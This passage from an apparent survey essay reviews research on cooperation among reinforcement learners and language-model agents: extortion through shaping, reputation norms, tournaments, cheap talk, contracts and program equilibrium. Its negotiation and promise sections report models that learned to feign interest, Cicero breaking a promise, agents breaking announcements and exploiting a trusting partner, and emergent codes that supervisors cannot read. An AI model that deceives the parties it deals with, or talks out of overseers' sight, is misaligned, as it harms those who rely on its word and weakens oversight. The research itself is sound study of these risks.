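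Later methods produce cooperation partly through extortion. LOLA has to assume how the other agent learns, and the assumption is wrong if the other agent is also a shaper. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by treating a long stretch of play, in which the other agent updates several times, as one learning problem. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this leads to cooperation. A shaper learns to extort ordinary learners. When two extorters meet, each rewards the other only for cooperating, and both become more cooperative. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner, because the agent learns to shape by playing ordinary learners and becomes more cooperative by playing other shapers.

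Weis, Meulemans and their co-authors then removed the division between ordinary learners and shapers. Their agents learn at two speeds. During a match of 100 rounds, an agent's parameters stay fixed, but it adjusts its moves to what the other player has done so far. This is *in-context learning*, which large language models also do. Between matches, training changes the parameters. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple programs with random settings, without being told which it was facing. In experiments with two training algorithms and ten random seeds, these agents came to cooperate with one another.

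To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to work out within a match which program it faced and to play the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the points.
3. They trained two such extorters against each other, and both moved toward cooperation.

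Two further tests ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner, so they had little reason to adapt within a match. In the other, the agents knew from the start of each match whom they were facing. This information hurt cooperation because an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn from the opponent's moves, so the opponent can't use those moves to shape its behavior.

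The game and the networks were small, so the paper's claim to have found a scalable path to cooperation is still a conjecture. The second step also matters for safety, because a deployed language model usually has fixed parameters and adapts only to its context, much like the frozen agent. A negotiating agent trained against such a model may well learn to extort it, since the model can't learn to extort in return. Developers who use shaping should therefore record how the agents divide the gains as well as how often they cooperate.

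### Reciprocity through reputation

Agents that never meet twice can still reciprocate if they learn how the others have behaved. Under *indirect reciprocity*, A helps B, and C later helps A because of it. The standard model is the donor game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*.

In a simple version, a donor's *image score* rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and players help only those whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give qb > c as the condition under which free riders can't profit, where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, *b* is the recipient's benefit, and *c* is what the donor gives up. If the benefit is twice what the donor gives up, donors need to know the score more than half the time.

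Under image scoring, as long as everyone is helping, players who help indiscriminately do just as well as players who check scores. If the indiscriminate helpers take over, nobody is left to refuse free riders. Under more stable norms, the recipient's reputation also affects how a donor is judged, so a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation keeps its own good one.

Language models disagree on this point. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios and asked whether the donor deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping a person in good standing and disapproved of refusing, but they split over how to judge someone who refuses to help a person in bad standing. The researchers then simulated 100 players who judged one another by each norm, with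 help worth five times as much to the recipient as it cost the donor.

When everyone shared the same record of reputations, cooperation reached about 96% under *stern judging*, which approves of helping the good and refusing the bad, and disapproves of the reverse. It reached about 51% under image scoring and about 24% under *shunning*, which approves only of helping the good. When players kept private opinions instead, the norm taken from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was close to stern judging, led to almost no cooperation, while the one from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level. A likely reason is that players who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about whether a refusal was justified, so disagreements multiply. No language models played in this simulation, but the results suggest that one can't choose a good norm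 without knowing whether the agents will share a record.

### Why some societies of language models built cooperation

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve copies of one language model each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. The donor could see what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds the six richest agents moved on to the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

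Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of its five runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gained little, and several of its runs improved and then collapsed. OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous in all five. For example, one Claude agent in the tenth generation opened by giving 62% of its resources and cut its gifts to agents that had given less than 24%. A GPT-4o agent in the same generation opened with 6%, while one in the first generation had opened with 20%.

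Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations. Claude's agents started out more generous. They may also have been better at withholding gifts from free riders, though the evidence was weak. Finally, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. The experiment can't separate these causes.

The starting level of giving seems to have mattered even within one model. The average gift in the first generation was 50%, 53% and 54% in the three Claude runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the calculation above, in which reciprocity spreads only if enough players reciprocate from the start.

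Information about others' past behaviour mattered as well. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. In another version, donors could spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's agents grew richer although they used this power in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini's used it in 14% and grew poorer. All these models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment does refute the idea that any capable language model will develop norms of reciprocity if it has the chance.

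### Letting strategies compete

A language model can also write down a complete strategy before play starts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies of each type under each of three prompt styles, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake.

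The researchers then simulated selection in a population of twelve players. At each step, every player met every other. The simulation then copied one player, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, an attitude that a third of the players started with would take over in a third of the runs.

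Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table shows how often aggression took over, as a range across models and prompts.

| Starting population | If attitude made no difference | Two older models | Four newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third aggressive, no mistakes | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
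| One third aggressive, 10% mistakes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no mistakes | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, 10% mistakes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, aggression always did worse than chance, even when it started with a majority. Most cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat. They earned close to the full reward with one another and retaliated against aggressive strategies. Aggressive strategies also did badly against each other. GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged 1.02 points a round, when mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1.

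Aggression did better with mistakes under nearly every prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a player can no longer be sure whether a defection was deliberate. With both mistakes and an aggressive majority, only Gemini 2.5 Flash ended clearly above the 67% baseline, at 77% and 73% under two of the prompts.

One style of prompt, which had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy, made aggressive strategies more competitive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of what the cooperative strategies earned. Willis and colleagues had seen a similar effect in the older models and traced it to the rewritten strategies cooperating more. The more competent aggressive strategies therefore showed considerable restraint, but they were also harder for cooperative strategies to displace.

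These results support the hopeful claim more than most in this field, but they have caveats. Matches of 1,000 rounds are far longer than the threshold requires. The experimenters specified the attitudes, so the results don't show which attitude a model would adopt unprompted or which one its users would ask for. Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between models from different companies, but each company's model also coded its own strategies, so differences in coding skill may explain part of the gap. The two Gemini models also differed greatly from each other.

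### When the future gets shorter

The threshold can be tested by varying the chance that a match will end, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did in tournaments with language models. The models saw that chance and the history of the match before choosing each move. They played against one another and against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. There were 24 players, and the better scorers gained copies over five phases. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold against permanent retaliation is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), again one half.

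| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Only the last row is below the threshold. In that row, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from two players to sixteen, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end but still chose cooperation because it "could foster trust".

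The Gemini model thus adjusted better to the situation, but it cooperated only when doing so benefited it. In a tournament made up mostly of language models, with a 90% chance of another round, it cooperated 93% of the time. GPT-4o mini's cooperation didn't depend on the prospect of another meeting, which made it a safer partner but also easier to exploit.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. They argue that varying the length of the game shows the models were reasoning, not recalling the literature. But the models could have recalled the rule that a shorter future favours defection, which is one of the best-known results in that literature. Whether Gemini derived the rule or remembered it matters little for predicting its behaviour, though.

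### Large anonymous groups

All these strategies rely on knowing who did what. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies without that knowledge. In each round, a player could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three group games, under instructions to serve either the group or themselves. The researchers simulated 2,000 generations of 512 users, who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher scores. The percentages show where the total reward fell between the worst and best possible results.

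| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, selfish instructions took over in every game. A player in such a group can't retaliate against a defector alone, because if it stops contributing, it hurts the other 62 players just as much. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high scores attract imitators.

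Anonymity isn't the only cause, because players also have more reason to keep their money in a large group. In the common-fund game, each unit a player pays in is doubled and divided equally among the group, so the payer gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### What deployed agents would need

Reciprocity requires partners that can recognise each other, remember what happened and expect to meet again. Many deployed agents may lack all three. An assistant that keeps no memory between tasks can't retaliate against an agent that defected earlier or reward one that cooperated. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that share a rate-limited online service, know nothing about one another and have no way to agree on fair use. *CoopEval* found that repeated interaction supports cooperation much less well when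 partners keep changing.

The threshold also applies to recognition, because failing to recognise a defector has the same effect as forgiving it. With a 90% chance of another round, an agent playing tit-for-tat has to identify and answer about 56% of defections to make them unprofitable. If it recognises its partners only half the time, they gain by defecting, however willing it is to reciprocate.

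Developers could give each agent a lasting identity that it can't easily replace, since an agent that can return under a new name escapes retaliation. They could also keep a shared record of past dealings, which would let agents use norms that depend on the other party's reputation. Identity alone may not be enough, as agents in Weis's experiment defected when they knew whom they faced but had no need to learn from the other's moves. Agents need to respond to conduct, with some forgiveness, and developers should test them with both accidental and deliberate defections. Developers also need to decide which agents should have such a record, because it would let the two petrol stations from the opening section punish each other's price cuts.

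## What communication adds, and when agents lie or ignore it

Reciprocity relies on a record of what each party has done. Two agents meeting for the first time have no such record, but they may still be able to talk. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked by the receiver. Agents that can explain their intentions should find agreements that silent agents miss, which is part of the case for expecting capable AI systems to be peaceful. But a receiver should act on a message only if the sender has little to gain by lying, which depends on the game.

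### The same message in two games

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters choose at the same time between a stag, which takes two people to catch, and a hare, which takes one.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Neither hunter gains by exploiting the other, so this isn't a social dilemma. The danger is hunting stag alone. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns A 4*p* on average and hunting hare earns 3, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 75%.

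A message can supply the missing confidence. Suppose A starts at 60%, and B then announces that it will hunt stag. Every B that plans to hunt stag would say so, and perhaps a share *m* of those that plan to hunt hare would say it too. After the message, A's confidence should be

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4m)

If a quarter of the hare hunters lie, this comes to 86% and A should hunt stag. If half of them lie, it is exactly 75%, and if all of them lie, it is still 60%, so A has learned nothing. With these payoffs, hare hunters have no reason to lie, because they get 3 whatever A does.

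The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a small change in the payoffs removes this reassurance. Suppose two hare hunters get in each other's way and earn only 2 each. A hare hunter now earns one point more if A hunts stag instead of hare, so it will announce "stag" as well.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B's promise to cooperate gives A no incentive to cooperate, because A earns 1 point more by defecting even if it fully believes B. B also gains whenever A cooperates, so B would make the same promise whether it planned to cooperate or defect.

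Repetition makes talk useful again because, with a 90% chance of another round, the choice between tit-for-tat and constant defection has the structure of a stag hunt. A message only has to raise A's confidence that B will reciprocate above one-ninth, the threshold calculated earlier. But a constant defector still gains if A believes it will reciprocate, as in Aumann's version of the stag hunt.

### Agents that invent their own signals

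Reinforcement learners usually start without any language, so researchers can see whether one develops. The most common test is a signalling game, which *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes in four steps:

1. A sender observes an object.
2. It sends a string of symbols, which mean nothing at first.
3. A receiver sees the message and several candidate objects, and picks one.
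4. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picked the object that the sender saw, and training adjusts both of them.

A sender and a receiver can develop a code from a chance habit. Suppose the objects are red or blue equally often, and the sender happens to use a certain symbol for 60% of the red ones and 40% of the blue ones. A receiver that answers this symbol with "red" is right 60% of the time, so training strengthens that answer. The sender then earns more reward by using the symbol only for red objects. Neither agent has a reason to mislead the other, because they share the reward.

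The resulting codes can differ a lot from human language. People use shorter expressions for frequent meanings. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that artificial senders instead use the full capacity of the channel, because longer messages are easier for the receiver to tell apart. A code that works well for the agents may therefore be hard for a human supervisor to read.

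Most of these successes come from cooperative settings. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study in which the agents competed for rewards without any common goal. But competition with an outside rival can help agents develop a language. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that a team developed its language faster when it competed with a similar team.

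### Negotiators with something to hide

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose interests partly clashed. Pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had its own private value for each item. They took turns for four to ten rounds, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. Without a deal, both got nothing. Depending on the version, the agents could see each other's proposals, exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, do both, or do neither.

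Selfish agents learned only from their own reward, while "prosocial" agents learned from the sum of both agents' rewards. The researchers measured how much of the best possible joint reward each pair obtained.

| Pair | No communication | Symbols only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. In prosocial pairs, one agent spoke and the other listened. A separate program that read only the messages and the item pool identified the speaker's private values 81% of the time, compared with 25% at best for selfish pairs and 20% for guessing.

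Selfish agents negotiated when they could see each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. Both agents lowered their demands during the game, and each got more than half of the value it could have had.

Cao and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm in one game, so they go too far in taking their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. Their agents also had no memory of earlier games, and the researchers suspect that repeated play would make talk more credible, because a negotiator could punish a lie. Even so, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas, the family of games that includes Gathering.

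Another experiment complicates the case for giving agents lasting identities. A selfish agent negotiated with a community of ten agents, one of them prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and both sides could see each other's proposals, it got 81% of its maximum from the prosocial agent without name tags. With name tags it got 96%, because it could tell which agent to exploit.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which people divided books, hats and balls without knowing what the items were worth to each other. They trained a model to imitate these dialogues, then trained it further by trial and error to score points in negotiations with a copy of the imitator that had stopped learning. They also had the model simulate the rest of the conversation several times before choosing each message.

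The improved model learned to deceive, although nobody had designed it to. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth anything to it. It first asked for the books as well, then gave them up as if making a concession and took both hats for the full 10 points. The human data contained little deception, so the model probably didn't learn this by imitation, but because feigning interest earned points and training rewarded it.

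| Model, playing against people | Average score | Person's average score | Games ending in a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained and planning for points | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

In the games that ended in a deal, the tougher model averaged 8.0 points. But people often preferred no deal to giving in, so over all games it earned slightly less than the imitator, and its partners earned much less than the imitator's partners. The tougher model had practised against the imitator, and the two reached a deal in 94.4% of their games. A negotiator that trains against a partner so willing to agree doesn't learn how many points it can lose by being stubborn.

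### Why people respond to empty talk

Communication helps people cooperate in social dilemmas, which it would not do if they behaved like the selfish agents. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 measurements from experiments with people and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages, and communication helped more in larger groups.

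One explanation is that people feel bad about breaking a promise, which the payoff table leaves out. Suppose a person who defects after promising to cooperate would give up *k* points to avoid that feeling. Defecting is then worth 2q + 1 − k points and cooperating is worth 2q, where *q* is the chance that the other player cooperates. Keeping the promise is therefore better whenever *k* is greater than 1.

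People may also dislike exploiting someone who cooperates with them, whether or not they promised anything. If that dislike lowers the payoff from exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 1, defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does. Cooperating earns 2*q* on average, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, so it is better when *q* is above one half. The game is then a stag hunt, and a message can give players the confidence they lack. This fits Balliet's finding about face-to-face discussion, which gives people more evidence of whether the other person is sincere.

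A machine can use this human responsiveness. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues built an algorithm for repeated games that could choose short messages from a fixed list, including proposals, threats and reproaches. People and the algorithm seldom cooperated without messages, but when they could exchange them, they cooperated about as often as people did with one another. The algorithm generally did what its messages proposed, while many human players broke their word.

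This is good evidence that honest talk helps when the partners are people and the game continues, but not that learning agents will discover honest talk by themselves. The researchers wrote the messages in advance and programmed how they related to the algorithm's behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the signalling "heavily engineered" for this reason.

### Language models that talk before they act

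Language models can make and interpret promises from the start of a game, without first having to invent a code. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a four-player stag hunt and let each player send a single word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

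They also tested communication in a ten-round game in which four players contributed tokens to a fund, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. Players could then pay to punish one another.

| Multiplier | Talk | Share contributed | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

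With a multiplier of 1.6, a player that contributes one token gets 0.4 back, so the game is a dilemma. Talk raised contributions in this game but lowered payoffs by nearly a third. Madmoun and Lahlou say agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4.0, a contributor gets its whole token back, so there is no dilemma. Talk produced perfect cooperation only in this second game. A developer who measured only contributions would have judged talk a success in both games, despite the lower payoffs in the first.

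The best-known test of discussion over a shared resource is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, learn what the others took and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Of the 15 models tested, even the best sustained the resource for the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. Removing the discussion increased overuse by about a fifth.

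GovSim's agents could see one another's catches and expected to meet again, so talking could help them agree on a catch, such as 10 tons each, and notice who broke the agreement. This is closer to the repeated game above than to a promise between strangers. Those 2024 models are now old, but newer small and mid-sized ones still struggle. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version in which an agent leaves the game for good if it catches too little and has no savings. When fish were plentiful, groups that could only talk lasted all twelve rounds without losing anyone this way in 52.5% of runs. When the lake shrank until there was just enough for everyone, the figure was 5%. The study had no silent group for comparison, so these figures don't show how much talking helped.

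Talk can also make agents more consistent without making them cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that messages before play mostly made four small models' choices steadier from round to round, but a player can also defect consistently. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

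### Do language models keep their promises?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what each model and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. The experiment covered every possible combination of announcements in six games. The models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29.4% for the small Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

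That figure overstates dishonesty because the experimenters wrote the announcements and instructed the models to maximise their payout. They also covered every combination of announcements, including many promises that nobody should keep. In the game about a shared lake, one combination has every player promising to catch so much that the lake collapses.

Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. This suggests some restraint, though the two kinds of opportunity mostly came from different games. The models' written reasoning usually showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise.

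In the follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own promises. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, took turns making a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards they gave one another trust scores, which they saw again before writing the next plan. The table shows how much each model's rate of broken announcements varied between games when all five agents were copies of that model.

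| Model | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (group reward depends on the lowest effort) | 96.7% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (group reward depends on the lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer to pay) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar that is fun only if under half attend) |

The minimum-effort game resembles a stag hunt, since working hard is worthwhile only if everyone else does too. Two of the three models were more honest in this game than in the others, as the theory predicts. A single honesty score for a model would hide this variation between games.

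In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had usually described the deviation in their private plans beforehand. That seems to contradict the earlier finding that models break promises without noticing. The results likely differ because the follow-up asked each agent in the same prompt what it would do and what it would say, which may also have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

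The restaurant game shows that a broken promise reveals little about cooperation. Five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner ends up with 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, that diner gains 5 points of enjoyment but pays only a fifth of the extra 6, coming out 3.8 points ahead.

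GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, ordered expensive dishes and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs and earned 2.99, because they announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models at first usually announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, all five announced expensive dishes and ordered them. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 each because they were all still defecting.

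In mixed groups, some agents also earned far less than others. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 points a round while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The Llama agent ordered cheap dishes when the others announced they would, apparently treating the announcements as commitments, and the others then ordered expensive ones. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. It kept earning less through all ten rounds, although it could see after each round which agents had broken their word. The gaps were much smaller in the other games.

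### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and can break any agreement. In 2022, a team at Meta published Cicero, a program that played 40 online games against people. Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Cicero used a planning system to predict each player's moves and to choose moves for itself and its partners. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages that fitted the chosen moves, and filters removed many of the bad ones. The team described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Its messages were meant to match its plans when it sent them, but it revised those plans during the game and was not bound by earlier promises.

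In *AI deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues dispute this description. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. They argue that Cicero couldn't have changed its mind in this case, because it had agreed on the attack before making the promise.

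Linking messages to plans is a real constraint that the negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* lacked, and filters can fail without anyone intending it. But one clear violation shows that the constraint wasn't reliable. Even a reliable one wouldn't tell a partner what Cicero will do, because a plan it states sincerely may change in five minutes.

It is also uncertain how much talk contributed to Cicero's success. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and had limited ability to persuade or deceive.

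### Whom to believe

Agents gain less from lying when the receiver can spot it. Anthropic tested how well a Claude model could spot lies by having it make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that this might happen. The model could still find the liar because false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

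Newer models generally did better. When the liar lied most often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

A second experiment needed the opposite skill. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36%. Those groups did worse than chance because discussion led them toward what everybody already knew.

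More trust can't solve both problems, and neither can less. Suppose an agent accepts a report that contradicts everyone else with probability *t*, regardless of who sent it. If a share *s* of such reports are false, its chance of being wrong is

st + (1 − s)(1 − t)

When 80% of lone reports are false, an agent that always trusts them is wrong 80% of the time, and one that never trusts them is wrong 20% of the time. When only 20% are false, these error rates swap. When half are false, the agent is wrong half the time at any level of trust *t*. To do better, it has to distinguish between reports, for example by checking whether a source has contradicted reliable ones before or can show its evidence.

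Trust also can't help if the member with the decisive fact never mentions it. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because the person who knows the fact either doesn't volunteer it or doesn't press the point once the others agree with each other.

The more capable model did better in both experiments, so better models seem to become better listeners, which supports one part of the hopeful claim. However, a company ran these tests on its own models, using scripted liars that didn't adapt. A capable sender might also learn to lie in ways that avoid contradiction, which neither experiment tested.

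### Designing for honest communication

Developers can expect a message channel to help most when the agents share a goal and lack only confidence in one another. The one-word messages in the stag hunt suggest that the channel can be very simple. A small vocabulary that people can read also reduces the risk that agents will develop a private code, which matters because they can use the same channel to fix prices.

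Where interests clash, developers should record what agents announce as well as what they do and earn. Anyone who measured only trust or honesty would think the restaurant game was a success. Groups that mix models from different companies need their own tests, because the Llama agent's trust did it no harm until it met partners that broke their word. An explicit rule about whether an announcement is a commitment might prevent such misunderstandings, but *When Agents Lie* didn't test one. With a rule alone, a diner would still gain 3.8 points by breaking it.

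Developers who train agents to negotiate should include partners that walk away and partners that remember lies. For group decisions, they could have each agent write down what it knows before it hears the others, so that those facts are available before any consensus forms. They could also keep a record of which sources later proved right, so that agents can discount a liar without ignoring everyone who disagrees.

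## Contracts, mediators and sanctions

In the restaurant game, a diner could gain 3.8 points by breaking a promise. If the diner then had to give the other diners 4 points, keeping the promise would be the better choice. A *commitment device* is anything that makes a promise or threat credible by removing or penalising the option to break it. Unlike reciprocity or cheap talk, such devices can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players who meet only once.

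### A contract that changes the payoffs

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now earns half a point more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would work, because defecting gains exactly 1 point, and neither player has to make the payment if the contract works. Both players should also be willing to sign, since each gets 2 points with the contract and 1 without it.

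*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the game Clean Up to introduce contracts among learning agents. One agent proposes payments that depend on what happens in the game, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Selfish agents in Clean Up leave the river dirty, but an agent could offer to pay for each square of river that another agent cleans. It gains from the offer if the extra apples that result from the cleaning are worth more than the payments.

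The researchers prove that, with such contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest total reward available, provided the agents can see everything that happens and can propose any scheme of payments. In Clean Up and Harvest, after a fixed amount of training, agents trained with their method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller choosing everyone's moves.

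The proof doesn't guarantee that the gain from a contract is divided fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could add a clause requiring B to give A 1 point for signing. B would then end up with 1 point, the same as without a contract, and A would end up with 3. In the proof's equilibrium, the proposer takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues say this may not matter for a fleet of robots with one owner but is clearly unfair in other settings.

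Joint acceptance also matters. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed that players will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they can only bind themselves to make payments, without needing the other's agreement.

### A mediator that plays for both sides

A *mediator* is a third party that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

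| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better than both if B also delegates. The mediator needs no payments, so it can help players who have nothing to transfer to each other. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone from defecting to delegating still gets 1.

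### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before they choose a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A submits it, B gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two players who both submit it therefore cooperate in equilibrium, even though they play only once.

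This program is fragile because it defects against a program that differs from it only in a variable name. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant one in *Robust program equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The small chance of cooperating without simulating stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always defects earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average against it, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half.

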